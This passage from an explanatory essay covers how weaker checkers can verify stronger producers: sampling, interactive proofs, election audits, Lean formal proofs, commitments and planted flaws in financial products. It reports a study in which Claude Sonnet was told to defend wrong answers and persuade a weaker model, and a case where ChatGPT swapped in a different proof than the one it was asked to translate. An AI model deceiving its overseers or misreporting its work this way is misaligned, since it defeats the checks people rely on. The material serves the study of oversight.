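Sampling is also unlikely to detect harm to small groups. If the agency has wronged only 50 people in 1,000,000, a random sample of 299 files has about a 1.5% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance of finding one, the auditor would need to read about 58,000 files. A hidden rule against people with one rare combination of circumstances could therefore go undetected through many years of honest random audits. Complaints would probably reveal it sooner, if the people affected could tell that something was wrong.

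### Spreading an error so that sampling finds it

Computer scientists have found a way to make a rare error easy to catch by spreading it across many places. If one number in a list of ten is wrong, a checker who looks at one number at random finds the error one time in ten. The checker can do better if the producer draws a smooth curve through the ten numbers (the polynomial of degree at most nine) and publishes its height at 1,000 places. Two different curves of this kind can meet at no more than nine places, so changing even one of the ten numbers changes the height at 991 or more of the 1,000 places. A checker who looks at one random place can then tell the right list from the wrong one at least 99% of the time.

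A probabilistically checkable proof applies this idea to a whole argument. The producer writes out the steps in a longer, encoded form, designed so that any attempted proof of a false claim fails a large share of the possible spot-checks. The checker also has to test that the published values lie close to some curve, because a cheating producer could publish anything. According to the PCP theorem, every claim in NP has such a proof, and a checker can test it by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is. Each test catches a false claim at least half the time, and repeating it lowers the risk of missing one, as in Freivalds' check.

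If the agency broke the statutory formula for 50 people, the statement "all 1,000,000 payments follow the formula" is false, and a few look-ups in the encoded proof would probably reveal it. Checking a few random payments instead would almost certainly miss the violations. The proof check works only if the agency fixes the proof before it learns which bits the checker will read, and if the checker knows the formula and holds the input data or a reliable fingerprint of them. Cryptography can help with both conditions, but the check would not catch false entries in the records. If a model misjudged 50 disabilities, there would be no formal statement to encode, so this method could not make the errors easier to find.

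### When the checker makes mistakes

All of these procedures assume that the checker carries out each check perfectly, but a person will sometimes misread a file. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) works out how much assurance is left when the human checker questioning an AI model makes mistakes.

Their analysis uses two numbers. The first, *q*, is the highest chance that a false claim passes one check when the checker does it correctly. In Freivalds' check, *q* is 1/2. The second, *c*, is the lowest chance that the checker does it correctly. A false claim is sure to fail only if the checker makes no slip and the check happens to hit an error, which has a probability of at least *c*(1 − *q*). So the chance that a false claim passes is at most

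1 − *c*(1 − *q*).

The checker keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each time the claim passes a check, the checker divides the score by the upper bound on a false claim's chance of passing, so a pass counts for more when that bound is low. The checker accepts once the score reaches 1/δ, where δ is the highest chance of false acceptance it will tolerate. For δ = 0.05, the score has to reach 20. The checker rejects if the claim fails any check or if time runs out before the score reaches 1/δ.

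The first theorem is that a false claim reaches the threshold with probability at most δ, whatever the producer does, including adapting its answers to earlier questions. When the claim is false, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best, since each gain comes with a matching risk of losing everything. A gambler who starts with 1 in such a game has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20.

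The second theorem concerns true claims. If an honest producer gives an adequate answer with probability at least *a*, a true claim that needs *n* passes is accepted with probability at least (*ac*)ⁿ. (In the general version, *a* and *c* can differ between rounds.) Extra checks therefore protect against false claims but also give a true claim more chances to fail.

An example shows how severe this is. Suppose a claim about a long list can be false only if at least 5% of the entries are wrong, and set δ at 0.05. The checker draws entries at random, so *q* = 0.95, and the producer always supplies adequate records, so *a* = 1. A checker who is right 95% of the time lets a false claim pass one check with probability at most 1 − 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.9525. The score reaches 20 after 62 passes. The theorem then guarantees only that the checker accepts a true claim with probability at least 0.95⁶², or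 about 4%.

If the checker is right 99.9% of the time, it needs 59 passes, and the guarantee rises to about 94%. The extra accuracy hardly changes the number of checks, but it determines whether an honest producer can pass them.

The 4% is a worst case, because it counts every slip as a failed check. If half of the slips left a good entry marked as good, the checker would accept a true claim about 21% of the time, and the audit would still be useless to an honest agency.

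### Rechecking

A checker can reject fewer true claims by rereading any entry that seems wrong and rejecting the claim only if the entry fails three readings in a row. If the checker is 95% accurate and its errors are independent, a good entry will fail all three readings about once in 8,000 times. Bad entries are more likely to slip through, because the checker is sure to catch one only if all three readings are right, which happens about 86% of the time. To keep δ at 0.05, it needs 69 passes instead of 62, but a true claim gets through at least 99% of the time. Because good entries seldom fail the first reading, rereading adds only about four readings to the whole review.

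That is a large gain for very little work, but it depends on the errors being independent. Someone who is tired may misread a figure once and get it right the next time, but someone who misunderstands the rule about household size will make the same mistake at every reading. A second person, or a tool that works differently, is therefore a better choice for the second look. Zhang and colleagues also require *c* to hold whatever the producer writes, including accurate records laid out so that they are hard to compare. Measuring average accuracy on tidy files wouldn't establish that.

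Letting the producer try again is riskier. If a review finds an error and the agency resubmits a corrected version, the new review carries its own 5% risk. An agency that could submit false claims 20 times would have up to a 64% chance of getting at least one accepted. Zhang and colleagues note that their theorems don't control the error across such cycles, so the checker would have to set a stricter δ or limit the number of attempts.

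Their own example of a conference schedule shows where random checks stop being worthwhile. The schedule has 100 requirements, such as that no speaker is in two rooms at once, and a single violation makes the claim "no conflicts" false. With a checker who is right 90% of the time and δ = 0.05, the schedule must pass 332 random checks, although going through the whole list would take only 100. The theorem also lets the checker chase suspicious entries if a fixed share of the questions stays random, but only the random questions count as evidence. If one question in five is random, the number of passed checks needed rises to 1,663.

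Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, with no human participants, in which a smaller AI model questioned a larger one in free conversation, without random draws or a threshold. They told the larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to defend wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 12 of them. When they also told Sonnet that its opponent was weaker and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18, though the difference could be chance. On 513 harder questions, with no instruction to deceive, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers without a change and only 25% of its right ones. Questioning of this kind can therefore be worse than no filter. The theorems apply only to checks with a known chance of catching a false claim.

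### Election audits

Election audits use random questions to test a system most people can't inspect. A risk-limiting audit compares a random sample of paper ballots with the result that the voting machines reported. Lindeman and Stark (2012) define the risk limit as the largest chance that the audit stops before a full hand count when the reported outcome is wrong, whatever the cause. The auditors keep drawing ballots until the evidence for the reported outcome is strong enough or they have counted them all.

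In the version that checks the machine's reading of each sampled ballot, a 10% risk limit lets the auditors stop after *n* ballots if

*n* ≥ (4.8 + 1.4(*o*₁ + 5*o*₂ − 0.6*u*₁ − 4.4*u*₂)) / *m*.

Here *m* is the winner's lead divided by the number of ballots cast. *o*₁ and *o*₂ are the numbers of sampled ballots on which the machine overstated the lead by one vote and by two votes, and *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the numbers on which it understated the lead by the same amounts. If *m* is 2% and the sample shows no discrepancies, the auditors can stop after 4.8/0.02 = 240 ballots. If the machine overstated the lead by one vote on a single sampled ballot, they need 310. If it instead counted one of the loser's ballots for the winner, which overstates the lead by two votes, they need 590.

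Simple sampling arithmetic gives a number close to the 240. Moving one ballot from the loser to the winner changes the lead by two votes, so a machine has to misread at least 1% of the ballots to create a false 2% lead. A sample of 230 with no errors rules out an error rate of 1% or more at 90% confidence, and the audit's formula gives a slightly larger sample. As with the agency's decisions, the sample size doesn't depend on the size of the electorate, but it grows as the margin shrinks, because a smaller lead takes fewer misread ballots to fake. At a margin of 0.2%, the audit needs at least 2,400 ballots, and a tie needs a full count.

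A record of how the machine read each ballot works as a certificate. Without it, auditors can only check whether the winner is ahead in the sample. Lindeman and Stark calculate that this takes 3,860 ballots on average when the winner has 52% of the vote. With the machine's readings, the formula gives 120 ballots for the same two-candidate race if there are no discrepancies.

Sampling smaller units also reduces the work, because auditors can learn almost as much from 100 randomly chosen ballots as from 100 randomly chosen precincts. Stark (2023) reports that Georgia's 2022 audit tabulated more than 231,000 ballot cards, while his proposed method, ONEAudit, would have needed about 1,300. Similarly, someone auditing the benefits agency should sample individual decisions from all its offices rather than read every file in a few.

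The 2011 audit in Merced County, California, followed the same order as Freivalds' check. The county scanned 7,120 ballots, and a doctoral student's software read the images, because the official machines could not report how they had read each ballot. The auditors posted the software's readings online before the audit. Then the four people present each contributed two digits to a starting number, which a public program used to choose the ballots to pull. Nobody could have known the sample in advance, and anyone could check the draw. All 198 sampled ballots matched the software's readings, which confirmed the official winners of two contests.

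These audits depend on an idea that the cryptographer Ronald Rivest called software independence. A voting system has it if an undetected fault in the software can't cause an undetectable error in the outcome. Voters mark the paper ballots themselves, so the ballots are a record independent of the system under review. The audit doesn't rely on the software, so it can work however complicated or rigged the software is. But officials have to guard the paper. Lindeman and Stark warn that an audit "might be mere theater" without convincing evidence that nobody has added, removed or altered ballots.

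The benefits agency is partly in this position. Employers' and banks' records could replace the ballots for checking income, but the agency's own account is often the only record of why it made a decision. In an election audit, a suspicious sample leads to a full hand count, so a false alarm doesn't overturn a correct result. The agency's payments could all be rechecked too, but having doctors reassess every disability case would be expensive, and a million files might not contain enough evidence to do it.

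### Claims about datasets and learned models

Some of the agency's claims are about a model it trained on data the checker has never seen. In 2021 Shafi Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff asked whether a developer could prove that such a model is close to the best of its type. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes the aim as checking the result of learning with far fewer resources than running the learning algorithm from scratch. Goldwasser and her co-authors found that the checker can use far less data than the developer for some types of model, but needs about as much for others.

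How much work the checker saves depends partly on what the developer claims. The claim that a model makes few mistakes is easy to test on fresh examples. *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) points out that when some model of the right type fits the data perfectly, a checker can test the proposed model with a number of random examples that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the error the checker will tolerate. For ε = 0.05, that is on the order of 400 examples, whatever the size of the problem. When no model fits perfectly, the developer has to show that no other model of the type would do much better. This is again a claim about every case, so fresh examples alone don't settle it.

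In 2022, Tal Herman and Guy Rothblum applied interactive proofs to properties of datasets that don't depend on what the values are called, such as how many different values occur or how evenly they are spread. If a producer knows the whole dataset, a checker can confirm such properties with far fewer samples than it would need alone. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, report a later result by Herman and Rothblum that for many natural properties, including whether all values are equally common, this advantage disappears if the producer, like the checker, has seen only a small part of the data.

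Couteau and colleagues separate the effort of collecting a case from the effort of judging it, which earlier research had mostly combined. This suits the agency, where pulling a file is cheap and having a doctor assess it is expensive. Suppose the agency claims that 1% of its disability decisions are wrong, and the auditor wants to find out if the rate is really 3%. The gap *g* is 0.02. The number of cases the auditor has to collect grows as 1/*g*², which is 2,500 here if we ignore constant factors. If the auditor worked alone, its doctors would have to judge all of them.

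With the agency's help, the doctors can judge far fewer cases. The agency first marks each of the 2,500 decisions as right or wrong. If the true rate is 3%, about 75 of them are wrong, so to report only 25, the agency has to falsely mark about 50 as right, which is 2% of the sample. The doctors then reassess 150 of the cases, chosen at random after the agency has handed in its marks. They find at least one false mark about 95% of the time. The number of judgements grows only as 1/*g*, so interaction saves most of the doctors' work. It doesn't reduce the number of cases that must be collected. Couteau and colleagues prove that no interactive proof can do so if the checker has to draw its cases from the real world and the rate is not too close to 0% or 100%. A checker can avoid collecting real cases by using a program that generates artificial ones, but then it learns only how the agency treats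 artificial claimants.

The arithmetic for the 150 cases assumes that the doctors and an honest agency would mark every case the same way. If they would disagree on some, a mismatch no longer proves that the agency lied. Couteau and colleagues' protocol for this situation works only when the gap *g* is more than twice the average disagreement. With a gap of 2%, the doctors and the agency would have to agree on more than 99% of the cases. That is realistic for sums and dates but seems unlikely for disability, where two doctors can read the same file and honestly differ.

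## What can proofs and tamper-evident records establish?

Formal mathematics has fixed rules of logic for judging proofs, whereas medicine has no rules that settle every disability case. A proof assistant is a program that uses those rules of logic to check whether every step of a proof follows from earlier steps. Lean, the proof assistant behind much of the recent news about AI and mathematics, is the best evidence so far that a simple checker can check the work of a far more capable producer.

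### How Lean checks a proof

A formal proof includes every step, even those a mathematician would leave for colleagues to fill in. As Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains, such a proof breaks each line of the argument into steps so basic that a computer can verify them.

Suppose a proof uses the fact that a whole number with an even square is itself even, and applies it to a number *n*. Lean's core, the kernel, checks that this fact already has an accepted proof, that *n* is a whole number, and that an earlier step established that *n*² is even. Then it accepts "*n* is even". These checks only match symbols against patterns, so they don't depend on what the proof is for.

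The kernel is only several thousand lines of code. People and AI models use much larger tools to find proofs, but those tools can't make the kernel accept a bad step, so nobody has to trust them. Someone who suspects a bug in the kernel can check the proof with a second kernel written by other programmers. Readers should also check that the author hasn't added assumptions or used "sorry", a Lean keyword that stands in for a missing step. Lean can report both automatically.

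Premise 4 holds for formal proofs about as well as it can anywhere. A better producer may write longer and stranger proofs, but the rules for accepting a step stay the same. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that a swarm of AI agents had written in 11 days. It had about 13 million lines, and Quanta reports that experts concluded it worked. In early November, the start-up Axiom Math announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a result spread over tens of thousands of pages that no human had fully understood. Axiom says it also found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable.

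### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, most of them produced by an unreleased model. They belong to 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation of the model on roughly 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. In August, every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a Lean proof, but only some of the October results did. The share of main results with a Lean proof is about 42% according to the repository, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports, and about a third according to Quanta.

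OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing 722. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. A human reader easily misses a wrong sign, but Lean's kernel will reject a proof step that depends on one. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims.

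Independent confirmation has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries most about the results without Lean proofs, which make up more than half of the total. On 29 November, nearly eight weeks after the release, Infobae was still reporting that experts questioned how little review the work had received. By then outsiders had publicly shown that a few manuscripts were wrong, and some specialists had said what they expected of the rest, but this fell far short of confirming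 all 372 results.

Some of the papers are also very hard to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague said he would have binned the paper if he'd received it as a journal editor.

### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

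Running Lean on the formalised results confirms that the formal statements are true, but someone must still judge whether those statements match OpenAI's claims. Four days after the release, *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal problem statements matched the original problems.

This is the specification gap again, and a single wrong word can cause it. The ternary Goldbach conjecture holds that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. Harald Helfgott's proof of it is more than 500 pages long. If someone formalising the conjecture writes "some" instead of "every", Lean will accept a one-line proof, because the example 7 = 2 + 2 + 3 is enough to prove the altered statement.

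A careful reader would catch that slip, but others are harder to see. In Lean, subtraction on the counting numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 is 0. Suppose a programmer uses this subtraction to define a claimant's balance as what the agency owes her minus what she owes the agency. Lean will then accept a proof that no claimant's balance is ever negative, even if thousands of claimants owe the agency more than it owes them.

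The expertise needed to judge a statement depends on the statement itself, and hardly at all on the length of its proof. Fermat's Last Theorem holds that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when *n* is greater than 2. A patient school pupil could compare this with the formal version without reading the 13 million lines that prove it. A theorem in modern geometry may rest on dozens of definitions, and a specialist has to read each one. In May 2026, Meta claimed to have formalised 26 mathematics textbooks, but Quanta describes the result as "riddled with errors".

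A written proof may also not match its Lean version. In September, OpenAI published a written proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, along with a Lean formalisation. The published claim was narrower than the one OpenAI had announced to the press, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen then compared the paper with the code in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) and found that they didn't match. For example, one estimate in the paper requires control over four extra derivatives (repeated rates of change) of a function, but the closest Lean theorem requires five, so it proves less than the paper claims.

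Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code proves the theorem, and they don't say that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, Lean checked a different proof from the one people are reading.

The same thing can happen with a much simpler proof. Bastounis and colleagues gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to translate it into Lean, ChatGPT returned a valid proof based on the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean rightly accepted the new proof, but the original argument was still wrong.

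An AI-run agency could similarly send a claimant a letter that explains her payment wrongly, along with a valid proof that the payment follows the formula. She would receive the right amount, but if she relied on the explanation when reporting a change in her circumstances, she could easily get the next form wrong.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. As with halting, this rules out a procedure that works for every text, but a person can still compare a particular statement with its translation. *Unit* (2026) suggests organising formal proofs so that their named steps match those of a detailed written proof. A person would still have to compare the two, but the matching steps would make this easier.

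### What "verified" leaves out

Computer scientists were arguing about this gap long before AI wrote proofs. In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that formal verification would never do for software what proofs do for mathematics. They thought mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, restate it in their own terms, use it and connect it with other results. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued that nobody would read a 20,000-line verification of a program the way mathematicians read proofs, so people could only believe it blindly or not at all.

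They also objected that people's requirements for a program start out informal, so turning them into a formal specification takes an informal step. Specifications for real systems can be enormous. They wrote that the French national railway's payroll needed more than 3,000 pay rates. They imagined a programmer whose program an automatic verifier returns with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program matched its specification, but not how dependable it was or what it would do outside its limits.

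Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan answered in *Social processes, program verification and all that* (2009) by citing results. Researchers had by then verified parts of operating systems and a compiler, a program that turns other programs into machine code. They had also produced a machine-checked proof of the four-colour theorem itself. Asperti and colleagues compared proofs that nobody reads to the machine code that compilers produce, which nobody reads either. Human reading also has limits. Reviewers worked for three years on Thomas Hales's computer-assisted proof about the densest way to pack spheres, and concluded that they believed it but couldn't check it thoroughly.

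Asperti and colleagues conceded most of the point about specifications. They drew on an older reply that separates two requirements for correctness: a formal proof that the program meets its specification, and an informal judgement that the specification meets users' expectations.

De Millo and colleagues turned out to be wrong about whether large verifications are possible and whether anyone has to read them. Their point about specifications has held up much better, and a benefits agency is more like the French payroll than Fermat's Last Theorem. They also insisted that a verification has value only if the specification and the program have independent origins. If the agency's own model translates the statute into a formal rule and then writes the payment software, the same misreading can end up in both, and the software would then break the law even though it matched the rule perfectly.

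### Committing to a rule in advance

In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey and colleagues combine proofs with another cryptographic tool, the commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The agency feeds its rule and a long random number into a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint, and publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the rule from it. If the agency later hands over the rule and the random number, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches the published one. The agency can't feasibly find a different rule with the same fingerprint, so it can't swap the rule once cases come in.

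For the benefits agency, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

1. Before the first case, the agency writes its rule as a program and publishes a commitment to it.
2. In each case, the agency commits to the data it uses, such as the claimant's income and household size.
3. It runs the program and sends the claimant the decision.
4. With the decision, it supplies a proof that the committed program gives this result for the committed data.
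5. The claimant, or anyone else, checks the proof. In a dispute, a court can order the agency to open the commitments.

If the rule involves chance, as in a visa lottery, the agency must also show that it didn't choose the random numbers to suit itself.

The proof in step 4 is a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, Ronen Gradwohl and colleagues published a method in 2007 for a producer to prove that it has solved a Sudoku puzzle without revealing any of the solution. The producer secretly relabels the digits (every 1 might become a 7 and every 7 a 4) and commits to each of the 81 cells separately. The checker then picks one of 28 tests at random (the 27 rows, columns and boxes, plus the set of printed clues), and the producer opens only the cells in that test.

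The checker should find nine different digits in a row, column or box. In the clue cells, it should find matching digits exactly where the original clues matched. A producer without a solution fails at least one of the 28 tests, so it passes a round with probability at most 27/28. Its chance of passing 380 rounds, each with a new relabelling, is below one in a million. The checker learns nothing about the solution, because it could have written down nine different digits in a random order itself. For computer programs, cryptographers combine commitments with algebraic tests like those in interactive proofs.

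### What the proof settles for a payment

For the claim "this payment follows the statutory formula", the procedure goes further than worksheets, because a claimants' association could check, without seeing anyone's income, that the agency applied the same rule in all 1,000,000 cases. The commitment also prevents the agency from inventing a rule afterwards to fit a decision it has already made. The agency has to publish the commitment, because if it sent each claimant a fingerprint privately, it could send different ones to different people.

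These proofs and commitments don't show that the rule is fair. The agency could commit to a rule that halves the payments of everyone from one town, and each halved payment would come with a valid proof. If the rule stayed secret, the people affected might not learn of it until a court opened the commitment.

The proofs don't show that the rule is lawful either. Suppose the statute withholds the benefit in any month in which a claimant earns more than £400, but the agency's program averages earnings over the year. A fruit picker who earns £2,000 a month for three months and nothing for the other nine averages £500 a month. The agency therefore refuses her for the whole year, although the law entitles her to nine months of payments. Each refusal comes with a valid proof, because the agency followed its committed program.

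To find that mistake, somebody who knows the law and can read code has to compare the program with the statute. But they need to do it only once for each version of the rule, and the result covers every claimant. A claimants' association might well be able to afford a lawyer to check each rule, even if it could never afford one for every case.

### What it costs to prove what a model computed

A payment formula has few steps, so proving that the agency followed it takes little computation. The proof is much harder to produce when the committed program is a large language model, which performs billions of multiplications for every word it produces. *zkLLM*, a 2024 paper by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, reported proofs for models of up to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). For the largest model, proving one complete run took just under 15 minutes on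 a graphics processor. The proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes, and checking it took a few seconds.

Checking was therefore a few hundred times faster than proving, but the agency would have to pay for the computing needed to produce the proofs. At 15 minutes each, proofs for a million decisions would take one processor more than 28 years. Newer methods may have lowered the cost since 2024, but many models an institution might use have far more than 13 billion parameters.

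Sampling avoids most of this computation. The agency commits to its model and to all of its decisions, an auditor draws 299 decisions at random, and the agency proves only those, which would take one processor about three days. If all 299 proofs are valid, the auditor can be 95% confident that more than 99% of the decisions came from the committed model.

The program that checks such proofs is small, but it can contain mistakes. Firsov and Livshits's *The Ouroboros of ZK* lists four checkers in use on the Ethereum blockchain, which range from 948 to 1,835 lines of code. In November 2023, auditors found a critical flaw in one of them, used by a network called Linea. To avoid a long exchange between checker and producer, systems like this compute the checker's random question from a hash of everything the producer has submitted. Linea's checker left some of the submitted values out of the hash.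 A dishonest producer could have adjusted those values after learning the question and forged a proof, much as a producer that knows the coin tosses can beat Freivalds' check.

Firsov and Livshits also cite a survey of more than 140 bugs in zero-knowledge systems. Some bugs are in the formal description of the computation, so a valid proof may show only that the computation followed a looser rule than the designers intended. Firsov and Livshits address faulty checkers by using a proof assistant to prove the checker itself correct. Firsov has a direct interest in getting this right because he works at Matter Labs, the company behind another of the four checkers.

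### False entries in a sealed record

These proofs all take the data as given. The agency can make later changes to the data detectable by keeping a tamper-evident audit trail. Each new entry includes a fingerprint of the one before it, and the agency regularly publishes the latest fingerprint. If anyone alters an old entry, its fingerprint and all later ones change, so they no longer match what the agency published. This check can run on a laptop and requires no knowledge of benefits.

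But a match shows only that nobody has changed the entries since the agency published the fingerprint. It doesn't show that an entry was true when the system made it, or that the system recorded everything it should have.

The British Post Office scandal shows how much harm false entries can do. In 1999 the Post Office began introducing Horizon, a Fujitsu accounting system, in its branches. The sub-postmasters who ran most branches were generally liable for any gap between the cash they held and the amount Horizon calculated. Bugs in Horizon created gaps where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, British authorities prosecuted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon's data, and the Post Office itself brought about 700 of the cases.

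One of the bugs appeared in 2015 at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The branch transferred £8,000 in cash once, but Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the accounts came out £24,000 short. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the three false entries along with the correct one.

In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts without the sub-postmasters' knowledge. Sealing the records could have exposed edits to old entries, but a false transaction added as a new entry would have gone into the sealed log like any other.

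The courts that convicted sub-postmasters mostly trusted Horizon. The Post Office used the software's records as proof that money was missing, and English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence, including the records of known bugs, so the accused needed information from them to challenge Horizon's figures. In 2024, about 25 years after Horizon was introduced, Parliament passed a law to quash the convictions.

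The sub-postmasters lacked an independent record, meaning evidence that the institution didn't make and can't alter. Bernard Madoff's investors also lacked one when he sent them statements of trades he had never made. The benefits agency could give claimants a digitally signed receipt for every document they send in, which would add to the income records that employers and banks hold. If a medical report later disappeared from the file, the claimant could use the receipt to prove that the agency had received it.

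Receipts can prove what the agency knew, but not why it rated a disability as mild. The agency could seal the explanation its model wrote at the time, but a model's written reasoning may not show how it decided.

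## Can a stronger institution hide flaws that a weaker checker cannot find?

Even complete and accurate records may not help a checker find a flaw that the producer has hidden in them. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering the primes from the result takes so long that much of online security relies on that difficulty. Someone who builds a financial product or an AI model can use similar difficulties to hide a flaw.

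### Bad loans in public view

In *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (2012), Arora, Barak and colleagues applied this idea to collateralised debt obligations, which pool many loans and pay the buyer unless unusually many default. In their model, a bank sorts its loans into classes, such as mortgages from one region to borrowers with similar credit scores. Loans in good classes default half the time, and loans in a few "lemon" classes always default. Only the bank knows which classes are lemons, but every buyer can see which classes went into each product.

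Suppose there are six classes of loans, and classes 2 and 5 are lemons. Each of six products contains one loan from each of three classes, and pays £100 unless all three loans default.

| Product | Classes in an honest mix | Classes in a rigged mix |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 |
| B | 1, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 6 |
| C | 1, 2, 6 | 2, 3, 5 |
| D | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 4, 6 |
| E | 3, 5, 6 | 1, 3, 6 |
| F | 2, 4, 6 | 2, 4, 5 |

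Each class appears three times in both mixes. In the honest mix, every product contains one lemon and fails a quarter of the time, so 1.5 products fail on average. In the rigged mix, A, C and F each contain two lemons and fail half the time, while the others fail one time in eight, so 1.875 products fail on average. Buyers who pay the honest price for all six products lose £37.50 on average, although the bank has added no bad loans.

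A graph of this has a dot for each product and each class, with a line joining each product to every class it contains. The rigged mix has all six possible lines between products A, C and F and classes 2 and 5, while the honest mix has three. A cluster with far more lines than chance would produce is called a dense subgraph, or a planted dense subgraph if someone put it there on purpose.

In a list this short, a buyer would soon notice that 2 and 5 keep appearing together. CITP's *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post on a Princeton University blog, gives an example with 1,000 products and 1,000 classes. If 20 of those classes were lemons, a buyer who tried every set of 20 would have to examine about 3 × 10⁴¹ sets.

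The cluster can also be a small share of the product's loans. For example, a product might contain 10,000 independent loans from good classes and pay nothing if more than 5,150 default. About 5,000 will default, give or take 50, so the product fails only about 0.1% of the time. If the bank replaces 400 of the loans with lemons, the expected number of defaults rises to 5,200 and the product fails about 85% of the time, even though 96% of its loans are as good as before.

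### What the derivatives result assumes

Good algorithms don't need to try every set, so Arora and colleagues have to assume that even the best ones fail. Suppose *M* products each contain *D* loans, drawn from *N* classes. The bank picks *m* products and fills *d* places in each with loans from 2*n* lemon classes. The assumption is that if the cluster is faint enough, no algorithm that runs in a feasible time can tell this arrangement from a random one noticeably better than by guessing. One condition is that (*md*²/*n*)² is much smaller than *MD*²/*N*, so a bank risks discovery if it rigs too many products or puts too many lemons in each.

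This assumes that typical, randomly generated cases are hard, which is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which implies only that some cases are hard. Arora and colleagues chose almost the strongest version of this assumption consistent with the algorithms known at the time, and they note that a better algorithm would reduce the losses a bank could hide.

Those losses depend heavily on how the product pays. Suppose the lemons would cost investors £1 million if they bought the loans directly, and that 10,000 products each contain 10,000 loans, drawn from 100,000 classes. Ignoring constant factors, the formulas give a loss of £100,000 for all-or-nothing products with an honest mix and about £3.2 million with a rigged one. In the more common products, where payments fall gradually as defaults rise, the loss is £1,000 with an honest mix and about £32,000 with a rigged one. Rigging increases the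 losses on both types, but it leaves buyers worse off than if they had bought the loans directly only when the products are all-or-nothing.

One reader of the CITP post objected that the result was purely theoretical, since nobody had timed the calculation on real products and buyers might manage with an approximate price. Boaz Barak, one of the paper's authors, agreed that they hadn't studied real products thoroughly, but he expected real markets to make the problem harder. He said that buyers in practice ran simple simulations, which would miss a planted cluster. The result shows that full disclosure can fail to protect buyers, but it doesn't show that banks planted such clusters before the 2008 crash.

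If the assumption is right, the most sophisticated investment bank couldn't find the cluster either, so the buyers' problem isn't a lack of expertise. In some versions of the model, buyers can't prove the rigging even after the loans have defaulted.

### Prescribing the arrangement

An honest bank can't easily prove that its products are free of hidden flaws, because there is no known short certificate that a graph has no dense subgraph. The bank could let a public draw assign the loans, as the Merced auditors did with ballots. Zuckerman (2010) warns in *Certifiably Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives*, a response to an earlier version of the result, that a seller who can choose the time of the draw or the names of the assets could try many combinations and keep the most profitable. The seller would have to fix both in advance.

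Zuckerman's own remedy uses no randomness. The regulator prescribes which slots go into which products, using a pattern that mathematicians have proved to contain no dense cluster. The bank may put its lemons in any slots. Suppose each class goes into 100 products, and the pattern guarantees that any 20 classes together reach at least 1,900 different products out of a possible 2,000. Then, wherever the bank puts 20 lemon classes, at least 1,800 products contain exactly one of them. Buyers still lose money on the lemons, but the most the bank can gain from clever placement is a tenth of a simple worst-case estimate.

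A clerk can check whether the bank followed the regulator's pattern, even if no one can check an arrangement the bank chose for itself. This is a more precise version of Christiano's advice to reject whatever you can't check, because the regulator also says what it will accept.

### Hidden behaviour in a model

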